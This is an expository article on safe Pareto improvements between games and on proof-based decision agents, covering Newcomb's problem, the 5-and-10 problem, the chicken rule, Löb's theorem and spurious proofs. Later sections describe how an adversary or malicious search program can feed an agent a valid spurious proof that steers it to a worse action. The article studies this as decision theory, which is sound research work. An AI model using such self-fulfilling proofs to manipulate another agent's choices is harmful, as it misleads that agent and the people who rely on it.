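Only one player can gain in 71% of the games counted in the 46.3% figure, which makes it less impressive than it looks. Both can gain in about 13% of all games, compared with 8% for token games without payments. If the players also ignore any action that is worse than some random mixture of their other actions, the share rises from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments and from 10.6% to 16.4% for token games with burning. Real negotiations don't have independent random payoffs, so the comparison between methods is probably more informative than the percentages.

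### How hard the proofs are to find

Each proof above linked at most three games. With a long list of games and many correspondences between them, proving that one game is a safe improvement on another can be very hard. The claim is false if even one way of playing all the games fits the assumptions and makes the supposed improvement worse. Anyone can check such a counterexample quickly, but proving the claim means ruling out all of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2025 that deciding whether such a claim is true is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. It stays this hard even if the list includes only small games and the assumptions include the two core ones.

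Applying the inference rules, by contrast, takes only polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. So unless every problem of this kind has a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt, there must be safe improvements that the rules cannot derive. A puzzle from the constraint satisfaction literature shows why. Suppose four games each have the same three possible outcomes, and the assumptions require every two games to end differently. This is impossible, because four games cannot all end differently with only three outcomes. But the rules apply to at most three games at a time, and any three can all end differently, so applying the rules never reveals the contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer adapt the puzzle to consistent assumptions that imply a safe improvement the rules cannot derive.

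The rules miss nothing if the assumptions are max-closed. This means we can rank the outcomes within each game so that whenever outcome x₁ of one game can go with y₁ of another, and x₂ can go with y₂, the higher-ranked of x₁ and x₂ can go with the higher-ranked of y₁ and y₂. The ranking is only for the proof and needn't reflect anyone's preferences.

Max-closedness makes it possible to build a complete way of playing from local checks. If the rules have not excluded the combination of outcome a in one game with outcome b in another, we can assign every other game the lower-ranked of two outcomes, the highest-ranked one that can go with a and the highest-ranked one that can go with b. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that all these choices fit together, so there is a way of playing that includes both a and b. If none of the combinations that the rules allow makes the new game worse, the rules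 are enough to prove that it is a safe improvement. The puzzle with four games is not max-closed. If it were, the top-ranked outcomes of any two games could go together and so would have to differ, but there are only three outcomes for the four games.

Both core assumptions are max-closed, because when two games match outcome for outcome, we can rank the second game's outcomes in the same order as the first's, and we can put the outcomes that dominance removes at the bottom. Some looser assumptions are max-closed too. Suppose a joint project pays each player 8 if both work on it and 7 if both stay out. If only one works, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. It isn't clear what they will do. But if we change the payoffs only in ways that make working more attractive, it is reasonable to assume that anyone who would have worked before will still work. This assumption links the two games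 without requiring them to be isomorphic.

Finding a better game is a separate problem from proving that a given one is better. The 2021 paper showed that deciding whether the parliaments' method can improve on a given game is NP-complete, because the altered game has to fit inside the original. In token games the players can mix outcomes in any proportion, so the search becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time with or without burning or payments.

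### Would players treat the two games alike?

Expected-utility maximisers have a good reason to treat isomorphic games alike. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, and the formula 0.5v + 2.5 changes only these. In the token version of Chicken, daring against a swerver gains 1 instead of 2, and daring against a darer loses 5 instead of 10. Daring is therefore worthwhile at the same odds, and in the third equilibrium each player still dares with probability 1/6.

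Other players may not have this reason. A satisficer who will accept nothing below 4 has to dare in ordinary Chicken, where only the payoff of 5 is high enough. In the token game, two players who swerve get 4 each, so the same person might swerve. Labels can also matter. Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, and a table of utilities doesn't record what stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects play should count as part of the game, so that only games with matching contexts are isomorphic. This protects the assumption, but a list of payoffs is then no longer enough to show that two games match. They also note that drivers who play Chicken may value being admired for taking a grave risk, so an arrangement that removes the risk might also remove the admiration.

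The assumption about dominated actions is standard in game theory, but it can fail if the players meet repeatedly or can make binding commitments of their own. Chicken with Concede raises this problem because the players need the power to make binding agreements to set up the token game, and with that power player 1 might have paid player 2 to concede instead. The proof compares the token game only with what would happen if the players made no agreement, so a player who expects to get a better deal can still hold out for it.

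### Who picks among several improvements?

Chicken with Concede has other safe improvements. With suitable payments, the players could add 2 to each of player 1's payoffs and leave player 2's unchanged. They could also do the reverse, or add 1 to every payoff. All three resulting games are isomorphic to ordinary Chicken, and none produces a total above 8. Player 1 would prefer the first and player 2 the second, so they have something new to bargain over. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

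Agreeing on a safe improvement is a milder problem than the original one, because every option is at least as good for both players as no agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can be very accommodating and accept whatever safe improvement the other demands, provided that it cannot be safely improved further. In the dispute over the desert, even the most accommodating country benefits from avoiding war.

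In general, though, the accommodating player may get very little. In the random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked at cases where both players could gain but preferred different improvements. With token games and payments, a player who accepted the other's favourite got on average only 8.6% of the largest gain available to them, while the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise, gave each player about 62%. With artificial preferences for delegates and no payments, the figures were 46% and 82%. Payments create many more improvements, but they also make this kind of conflict more common. It arose in 8.4% of games with token games and payments, and in only 0.2% with artificial preferences and no payments.

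### Players who do hold probabilities

A player who is confident of winning might also refuse a safe improvement for fear of looking weak. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) examine when players who have probabilities and maximise expected utility would still choose a safe improvement. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting.

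In their example, two people each submit a program to choose one of three time slots for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may think that if their own program always chooses their favourite slot, the other's program will probably choose it too. Both then submit programs that always choose their own favourite, and the meeting doesn't happen.

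A program can guard against inefficient outcomes by renegotiating. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their default plans. If the result is inefficient and both programs name the same better outcome, they play that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating never lowers a player's expected utility, provided the player is certain that the other program won't treat the player's program worse for being willing to renegotiate.

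The programs still have to name the same outcome, which brings back the selection problem. So DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, and a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient one from the overlap. But a player that adds a modest outcome to its set might lose a better one that the other player would also have accepted. To prevent this, each program can make its set depend on how the other chooses its set.

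They prove that each player can then be willing to accept outcomes that guarantee both players at least a certain floor, without lowering their own expected payoff. A player's floor is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In both the meeting game and ordinary Chicken, each player's floor is 1, so the two people at least meet in the first game and avoid the crash at −9 in the second. Accepting these additional outcomes is safe because they give the other player either no more than that player's floor or no more than that player would have received anyway, so the other player gains no reason to bargain harder.

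This only partly solves the selection problem. The proof assumes that players prefer to renegotiate when doing so doesn't change their expected utility, and that they are certain the other program won't respond to the extra outcomes by withdrawing better ones. A player who thought such a response even slightly likely might have a reason not to add the extra outcomes. The floor also can't be raised in general. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when the players' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs under which both choose rationally and still get no more than their floors, even if their programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

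## How an agent can choose by searching for proofs about its own action

A program called world() takes no input and returns a number, the utility. While it runs, it calls a second program, agent(), and uses the action that agent() returns. Neither program involves chance, and agent() can read world()'s source code and its own. The designer doesn't know in advance what world() will be, but wants agent() to make it return as high a number as possible.

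To choose well, an agent has to compare what happens if it takes action 1 with what happens if it takes action 2. But its code already determines which action it will return, so taking the other is logically impossible. An outsider can still make the comparison by putting a different agent into the problem and running it again. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the outsider can do this only after dividing the universe into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the problem therefore cannot use this method.

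Proof-based agents treat "I take action 2" as a mathematical premise and search for proofs of what follows from it. The idea grew out of posts on LessWrong, a community blog. In 2009, Wei Dai asked in *Towards a New Decision Theory* what follows if a decision program returns one output rather than another. Every program that runs it receives that output, and any program that always gives the same answer must also return it, even if its code is different. Dai's agent chooses the output with the best overall result, counting the effects everywhere its decision procedure runs. This view became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent does not explicitly revise its probabilities when it observes something. The agent works out the consequences of each output using a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which Dai left unspecified.

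Vladimir Nesov developed the idea that an agent can control a program that has no inputs. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) describes a world that contains a predictor, agent2(), whose code looks nothing like agent() but always gives the same answer. An agent that is told only where world() uses its own action may treat the prediction as fixed and choose badly. Nesov therefore wants the agent to work out for itself how the result depends on its action. In August 2010, Vladimir Slepnev gave a specific algorithm for this in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, crediting Nesov, Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky with the ideas behind it.

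### Newcomb's problem, line by line

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A small box holds 1,000 dollars. A big box holds 1,000,000 dollars if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the big box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. Action 1 is taking only the big box, and action 2 is taking both.

```
world():
    if agent() = 1:  big_box = 1,000,000     (the prediction)
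    else:            big_box = 0
    if agent() = 1:  return big_box          (the choice)
    else:            return big_box + 1,000
```

Slepnev's agent looks through all proofs up to some fixed length L:

```
agent():
    for every proof of length L or less:
        if it proves "agent() = a implies world() = u":
            record action a with utility u
    return the action with the highest recorded utility
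```

If L is large enough, the search goes as follows:

1. Assume agent() = 1. The prediction puts 1,000,000 in the big box, and the choice returns the contents of that box. So "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000" has a short proof.
2. Assume agent() = 2. The prediction leaves the big box empty, and the choice returns 0 + 1,000. So "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" has a short proof too.
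3. The highest recorded utility is 1,000,000, so the agent returns 1, and world() pays it 1,000,000.

Neither proof examines the code of agent(). Both use only the fact that the two calls to agent() give the same answer.

Many philosophers would take both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them and together they always hold 1,000 more than the big one alone. This dominance argument treats the contents of the big box as the state. It requires the state to be independent of the choice, but in this program the same calculation produces the choice and the contents of the big box.

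A simpler agent could replace each call to agent() in world() with 1, run the result, and then do the same with 2. That works here, but it would miss a disguised copy of the agent, such as agent2(). The agent also can't run world() unmodified, because world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, without end. A search through proofs up to a fixed length avoids this loop because it always ends.

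### Why a false premise need not wreck the choice

In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So once the agent has returned 1, every statement that begins "if agent() = 2" is true, including "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000". An agent that acted on such a statement would take the wrong boxes.

If its theory is sound, the agent cannot find a proof of that statement within its limit. Suppose it did, and 5,000,000 was the highest utility it recorded. It would then return 2 and world() would return 1,000, so its theory would have proved a false statement.

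The same reasoning applies to whichever recorded utility is highest. The agent takes the action paired with it, which makes the premise true, so the world must return that utility. In Newcomb's problem the highest recorded utility is at least 1,000,000, because the search includes the short proof for action 1. Taking both boxes would return only 1,000, so the agent must take the big box alone.

Slepnev put the argument in terms of consistency. If the agent could derive a contradiction from "agent() = 2", it could also derive that action 2 yields any given utility, however high, because a contradiction implies everything. It would then take action 2, which would make the premise true and arithmetic itself inconsistent. If proofs are limited to length L, the argument requires the extra steps to fit within L too.

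Yet PA can eventually prove which action the agent takes by tracing its program step by step, and from that it can prove anything about the other action. In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev explains that this proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts, because the trace must describe the whole search.

Acting on true statements without requiring proofs can lead the agent to a worse action. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An adviser tells the agent that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1. Requiring proofs does not fully prevent this, because a spurious proof can also put the agent off a good action. A spurious proof is a valid proof about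 an action that holds only because the agent does not take it. The consistency argument guarantees that the agent gets the utility it expects, but not that it chose the best action.

### Searching without a length limit

Nothing in the world program determines what L should be. In December 2011, Slepnev removed it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, using an idea he credited to Nesov and himself. With a halting oracle, the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length:

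```
agent():
    if PA proves "agent() ≠ a" for some action a:
        return a
    for each action a:
        find a u for which PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The agent first applies the chicken rule, under which it immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take. So if PA is sound, it never proves that the agent will not take any particular action. PA therefore cannot prove that the same action yields two different utilities, since that would prove that the agent does not take it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can then find only a utility of 1,000,000 for taking just the big box and 1,000 for taking both boxes, so it takes just the big box.

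*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a version that tries the outcomes from best to worst. This version also needs a halting oracle.

```
agent():
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = o":
                return a
    return the first action on the list
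```

This agent needs only a ranking of the outcomes, not a utility for each. It also stops at the first proof it finds, whereas the 2011 agent needs a proof for every action.

Soares and Fallenstein run it on a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent cares only about its own payoff.

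| Outcome tried | Action tried | What follows from the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | The copy also cooperates, so the payoff is 2 | No proof |
| 3 | D | The copy also defects, so the payoff is 1 | No proof |
| 2 | C | The copy also cooperates, so the payoff is 2 | Proof found, so the agent cooperates |

The consistency argument explains why the first two rows end without a proof. If PA proved that cooperating leads to 3, the agent would cooperate at once and get 2, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proved that defecting leads to 3 but not that cooperating does, the agent would defect and get 1, so PA would again have proved something false.

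Two runs of the same program cannot give different answers, so neither player can get the payoff of 3 for defecting while the other cooperates. The usual argument for defecting assumes instead that the copy's action is independent of the player's own. Under that assumption, if the copy cooperates with probability p, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting always looks better by 1.

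An even smaller example shows how little such an agent can prove about itself. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, replaces the programs with two sentences of arithmetic. Let A be "the agent says yes" and U be "the agent gets chocolate". The agent says yes exactly when PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate:

$$A \leftrightarrow \Box(A \rightarrow U)$$

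If the rule is that "yes" earns chocolate, PA proves A → U immediately, so the agent says yes. If "no" earns the chocolate instead, U is equivalent to "not A". Then A → U is also equivalent to "not A", so the agent says yes only if PA proves that it says no. But "the agent says no" is a Gödel sentence in this case, so the agent can never prove it if PA is consistent. The agent therefore says no and gets the chocolate.

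### Proving directly that an action is best

The agents of 2010 and 2011 prove a utility for each action and then compare the numbers. An agent could instead look for one proof that settles the comparison. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, from 2012, Slepnev uses a statement of this form, where A is the agent's action and U is the world's result:

$$(A = a \rightarrow U = u) \;\text{ and }\; (A \neq a \rightarrow U \leq u)$$

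In Newcomb's problem, *a* is taking only the big box and *u* is 1,000,000. The agent needs an exact utility for one action and only an upper limit for all the others, however many there are. This resembles the stopping condition in B*.

The agent can choose even without knowing the exact utility of each action. Alex Mennen suggested looking for a number t such that one action yields at least t and the other at most t. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* uses only lower bounds. Its agent spends a fixed time collecting proofs that "A = a implies U ≥ u" and takes the action with the highest u. If the theory is sound, the agent receives at least that much utility.

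All these forms still contain a definite number. Suppose, as before, that the choice is between X + 3 and X + 1, and that action 1 yields X + 3 and action 2 yields X + 1. If the agent can prove that X lies between 0 and 1, Mennen's form works with t = 2.5, since action 1 yields at least 3 and action 2 at most 2. If X could be anything from 0 to 10, no t works, although action 1 is still better by 2.

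In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) describes an agent that cooperates if there are numbers a and b, with a greater than b, for which PA proves that cooperating yields a and defecting yields b. Nisan then asks what would happen if PA had to prove only that such numbers exist, without identifying them.

The agent would then always cooperate, whatever the payoffs. If it cooperates, let a be the actual result and b any smaller number; the statement about defecting is true because its premise is false. If it defects, let b be the actual result and a any larger number. The proof in PA covers both cases without using the payoffs, and an equally easy proof shows that defecting is better. Slepnev had considered a similar form, in which one action leads to an unknown utility and the other to less, and suspected it would not work.

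A comparison without values therefore needs something that stays fixed when the action changes. In the X + 3 example, the agent could refer to X as the output of a particular program and prove its results in terms of that output. But it would have to establish that the program does not depend on its action, because the program could contain a disguised copy of the agent.

### Chance, missing proofs and the cost of searching

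An agent can handle chance if the world program includes the probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that copies the agent 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the same payoffs as before, cooperating gives an average payoff of 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 0 = 1.6, and defecting gives 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4. If world() returns these averages, an agent can prove what each action yields and cooperate.

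In Slepnev's slides, the agent counts cases instead of computing averages. To get home, a forgetful driver has to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, but cannot tell them apart. The driver sees a coin flip at each junction and can base the choice on it. Continuing on heads and exiting on tails gets the driver home in one of the four equally likely pairs of flips, while always continuing or always exiting never does. The agent looks first for a rule that provably succeeds in all four cases, then in three, and so on.

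These methods fail if nobody knows the probabilities, or if the uncertainty is about mathematics itself. For example, an agent might suspect that another program usually agrees with it but be unable to prove how the two are related. It would then need to judge how likely various results are if it takes an action that may be logically impossible for it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a later theory in the same line, leaves reasoning from such impossible premises as a technical problem for others to solve. It notes that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims even though either the claim or its negation is probably contradictory.

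The three agents handle missing proofs differently. The 2010 algorithm does not specify what to do if the search finds nothing, though Slepnev suggested in the comments that the agent could return a random action or zero. The 2011 agent gives up if even one action lacks a provable utility. Soares and Fallenstein's agent defaults to the first action on its list, but only if it has found no proof for any action at any outcome.

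That agent can still miss the best action. Suppose action 1 yields 10, and action 2 yields 20 if standard set theory is consistent and 0 otherwise. PA cannot prove that set theory is consistent, so the agent chooses action 1, although most mathematicians would confidently choose action 2. Soares and Fallenstein expect proofs to be unavailable especially when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

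A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post proposed letting the agent add unproved assumptions to its premises, with more weight given to shorter ones. Slepnev replied that "false" is a very short assumption, and any utility follows from it.

The agents also need the problem to be extensional, which means that the result depends only on the agent's action and not on how the agent chose it. A world that read the agent's code could penalise every program that searches for proofs.

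These algorithms would be impractical anyway because the search takes too much computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols, and a proof about even a small program may be longer than 1,000 symbols. Slepnev called the method completely impractical. He wanted to define the correct decision "never mind the reasoning cost". The versions with a halting oracle cannot run on any computer.

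Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, so Slepnev suggested an agent that accepts proofs from elsewhere, for instance by reading books on game theory. A program can also find proofs without trying every text in order. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a project that expresses games between proof-searching programs in the proof-checking language Lean 4. An automated system writes the proofs that pairs of programs will cooperate.

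## Spurious proofs that make themselves true

If its theory is sound, a proof-based agent gets the utility it expects, but a spurious proof may still have put it off something better. The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars and keeps whatever it takes:

```
world():
    if agent() = 5:   return 5
    if agent() = 10:  return 10
```

*5-and-10*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, describes the faulty reasoning informally. The agent supposes that it takes the 5. Since it knows that it always takes the larger sum, it infers under this supposition that 5 is the larger sum, and concludes that it should take the 5. A person would see at once that something has gone wrong, but a program that searches for proofs can follow a similar argument in which every step is valid.

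### The derivation

Let A be the agent's action and U the world's result. The agent looks for a payoff for each action and stops looking once it has one. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives a derivation in which PA proves each of these lines:

1. A = 5 → U = 5, from the code of world().
2. □(A = 5 → U = 5), by adequacy.
3. (∗) The agent finds the proof that A = 5 → U = 5.
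4. □(A = 5) → □(A = 5), which is trivial.
5. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one action.
6. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because a false premise implies anything.
7. (∗) □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof that A = 10 → U = 0.
8. □(A = 5) → A = 5, because the agent would have recorded 5 for one action and 0 for the other.
9. A = 5, by Löb's theorem.

Lines 4 to 8 show only that if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5. Löb's theorem then gives a PA proof that the agent takes the 5, just as it did for the program that halts when it finds a proof that it halts. Since PA is sound, the agent does take the 5. The statement "if A = 10, then U = 0" is then true because its premise is false, and the agent never learns what utility it would have got from taking the 10.

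The starred lines require both that a proof exists and that PA can prove the agent will find it before any proof that gives a different payoff for the same action. PA cannot always prove this second condition. If it could, swapping 5 and 10 throughout the derivation would prove that the agent also takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

The problem also requires the agent to act on the first payoff it finds for each action. Slepnev's 2010 agent collected every payoff it could prove within a length limit and acted on the highest. A proof that taking the 10 leads to 0 doesn't harm that agent if it has also found the short proof that taking the 10 leads to 10. A comment on *A simple approach to 5-and-10* points out that the problem returns if the search stops at the first proof.

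An agent is much easier to trap if it always obeys a proof that it will take a certain action, and PA can prove that it does. Line 8 then holds by design for every action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that, by Löb's theorem, there is then a proof for every action, and an adversary could choose which one to show the agent.

### Does the argument confuse "provable" with "found"?

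*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the usual argument treats "PA proves this" as if it meant "the agent's search finds this". Suppose there is a proof that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 0. An ordinary agent can't conclude that it will act on that proof, because it might find a proof favouring the 10 first. To rule this out in general, it would have to prove that nothing it can prove has a shorter disproof, which is impossible. One could instead build an agent that ignores everything except this one statement, but that agent will either take the 5 or run forever, so it is unsurprising that it never gets 10.

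A commenter replied that the 5-and-10 problem is a test to apply to any decision algorithm. It checks what an agent considering the 5 assumes about the reasoning that would have led it to take the 5. The commenter agreed that failure is not inevitable, and that one usually has to alter an algorithm before running the test on it.

The objection is right about an agent whose search order is unknown, and Benson-Tilsen's starred lines make the same point. But some agents do get their proofs in a known order, or from a source they did not design. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program and checks it:

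```
world():
    if agent(search()) = 1:  return 5
    else:                    return 10

agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that some action is best:  return that action
    else:  work out the choice some other way
```

Here A stands for the output of agent(search()). A proof that an action is best must have the form Slepnev used for direct comparisons. Let X be the statement of this form for the worse action:

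$$(A = 1 \rightarrow U = 5) \;\text{ and }\; (A \neq 1 \rightarrow U \leq 5)$$

The malicious part is search(), which goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X and then gives it to the agent. If X has a proof, search() will find it, and the agent will check it, return 1, and get 5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second, since its premise is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that action 1 is best, and gets 5 instead of 10.

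The agent checked the proof correctly, so checking alone does not protect the agent from spurious proofs. It also matters which of the many valid proofs reach it first.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the branch that pays 10 first runs a long computation. A non-spurious proof that action 2 is best has to follow that computation to the end. The spurious proof does not have to analyze the branch, so it stays about as short as before. A designer might reasonably make the search start with actions that are likely to have short proofs, and it would then find the spurious one. If the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the same proof would lead the agent to the right action for a bad reason, and the agent's success would not reveal the fault.

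A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* takes another sceptical view. It argues that spurious proofs arise only because proof-based agents use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if I took the 10?". On this view, the "if" of logic was never meant for such questions, so it is impressive that the substitution works as often as it does and unsurprising that it sometimes fails. This diagnosis seems fair, but it doesn't give the agent anything to use instead.

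### How the chicken rule breaks the loop

Vladimir Nesov reports in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that he first stated the chicken rule in April 2011. Under this rule, an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take. His wording then was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

The rule blocks the derivation after line 5. If PA proved that the agent takes the 5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The rule would then make the agent take the 10, unless PA also proved that the agent doesn't take the 5. So PA can no longer derive A = 5 from □(A = 5), as it must for Löb's theorem to apply.

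That removes one spurious proof. If the agent has a halting oracle and PA is sound, no spurious proofs remain, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. PA cannot prove that the agent avoids an action, because the rule would then make the agent take that action. So PA cannot prove two different payoffs for one action either. It proves the correct payoffs from the code of world(), 5 for taking the 5 and 10 for taking the 10, and the agent takes the 10.

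Slepnev first wrote that taking an action the theory had ruled out would make the theory inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. Suppose the rule checks the 5 before the 10, and PA proves A ≠ 10. PA can then prove that the rule applies and that the agent takes either the 5 or the 10. Since PA also proves A ≠ 10, it proves that the agent takes the 5. The rule would require this only if PA proved A ≠ 5, so PA proves that it has a proof of A ≠ 5. PA could be consistent even if no such proof existed, but it would then be unsound.

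*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a case where an agent's choice is correlated with another event. The agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and someone with a scan of its brain proves that it will picture only a 5. Taking the 10 would contradict this, so any claim about what would happen if the agent took the 10 can be proved. The post concludes that the chicken rule misses this case because nobody has proved anything directly about the choice. With a halting oracle, however, the rule does catch it. What the agent pictures and how that relates to its choice together imply that it does not take the 10, so that statement has a proof and the oracle will report it. The objection has more force against an agent with a limited search, which might find the spurious payoff and miss the extra step.

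### Which search orders are safe

The chicken rule looks like a patch. Benson-Tilsen examined whether a better-organised search could make it unnecessary for a simple class of agents. Each agent has a halting oracle, so it finds any proof that exists. The world's payoff depends only on the action, and PA can prove the true payoff of each action. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in order and records the first one that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

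Such an agent records the true payoff of an action unless PA also proves a false one. In that case, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and so proves every payoff for it. The agent then records the first payoff on its list.

Suppose the agent in the 5-and-10 problem tries a payoff of 0 first for taking the 10 and a payoff of 5 first for taking the 5. If PA proved that the agent avoids the 10, the agent would record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and so would avoid the 10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent avoids the 10, and the agent takes the 5. Now suppose the agent tries 7 first for the 10. If PA proved that the agent avoids the 10, the agent would record 7 for the 10 and take it, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Ignoring ties, an agent with two actions takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff on the better action's list is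 lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff on the worse action's list.

Trying 7 first works only because the other action yields less than 7. A designer who knows the possible payoffs, but not which action yields which, cannot rely on this. If an action's list starts below its true payoff, the agent could instead take another action whose payoff lies between the two. Benson-Tilsen proved that the only search order that guarantees the best result starts every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol that ranks above every possible payoff.

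This is the chicken rule in another form. If PA proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for it and then take that action or another that PA had ruled out. Soares and Fallenstein's agent gets similar protection by trying outcomes from best to worst, so it needs no separate rule.

The theorem covers only agents with an oracle and fixed lists, in a deterministic world that they know completely. Benson-Tilsen offers it as small evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to limit what it knows about itself. The theorem does not apply to agents that act only on a proof that their goal will be met, which avoid the problem in a different way.

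### What the rule costs

An agent with the chicken rule can never prove what it is going to do. An onlooker who assumes that PA is sound can work out that the agent takes the 10, but PA cannot prove its own soundness, so the agent cannot reach the same conclusion. Benson-Tilsen describes this as the agent deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

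A stranger problem arises from what the agent's proofs are about. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others, called nonstandard, also contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. PA proves a statement exactly when it is true in every model of PA. In some nonstandard models, an extra number counts as the code of a proof of P, so □P can be true there even though P has no actual proof.

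When the agent looks for a proof that taking the 5 leads to some payoff, it is in effect considering every model in which it takes the 5. All of those models are nonstandard, because the agent actually takes the 10. In them, a fake proof that the agent does not take the 5 triggers the chicken rule, which makes the agent take the 5. This does no harm in the 5-and-10 problem, because the 5 pays 5 whatever the reason for taking it.

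Fallenstein found a decision problem in which a spurious proof leads an agent to take the worse action. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. A program that returns 1 gets 10. A proof-based agent that tries outcomes from best to worst takes action 2 and gets 5, because PA proves that action 1 leads to 0. In every model of PA where the agent takes action 1, there is a fake proof that it doesn't, so the payoff is 0. An argument from Löb's theorem excludes models where it takes action 1 for a better reason.

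The payoff in this problem depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on the action, so the problem is not extensional. One can design a problem to defeat any given agent, and an agent with a stronger theory than PA escapes this one, though a similar problem exists for its own theory. The example is troubling because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. It has a proof of exactly one payoff for each action, which normally means its reasoning has worked, but one of those payoffs is not what we would expect from that action.

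### Trusting the shorter proof

An agent might be able to recognise a spurious proof by its greater length. A genuine proof that taking the 10 leads to 10 uses only the code of world(), whereas a spurious one also has to reason about the agent's own behaviour. Readers suggested versions of this idea in 2011, and a reply warned that a maliciously chosen formal theory could make genuine proofs longer than spurious ones.

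Scott Garrabrant later stated the idea as an informal conjecture. If the shortest proof of "P implies Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "P implies not Q", then Q is what would really happen if P were true. Participants at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute failed to refute it so many times that they named it the "trolljecture". Then Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, set out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

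```
world():
    if agent() = 1:
        if PA is consistent:  return 10
        else:                 return 0
    else:  return 5

agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10":  return 1
    else:  return 2
```

PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0:

1. Suppose that A = 1 and U ≠ 0. By the code of world(), PA is consistent.
2. By the code of agent(), the search succeeded, so PA proves that A = 1 → U = 10.
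3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves A = 1, and hence U = 10.
4. Since PA is consistent and proves that A = 1 and U = 10, adding "A = 1 and U ≠ 0" to PA as an axiom would not produce a contradiction.
5. So PA with that extra axiom proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it must be inconsistent.
6. PA therefore refutes "A = 1 and U ≠ 0", which means that it proves A = 1 → U = 0.

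PA has no proof that action 1 pays 10. If it had one, the agent would take action 1, but PA would also prove that the agent doesn't, because it would have proved two different payoffs for that action. So the wrong payoff passes the shorter-proof test. Limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n doesn't help. The wrong payoff then has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof of the right payoff must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

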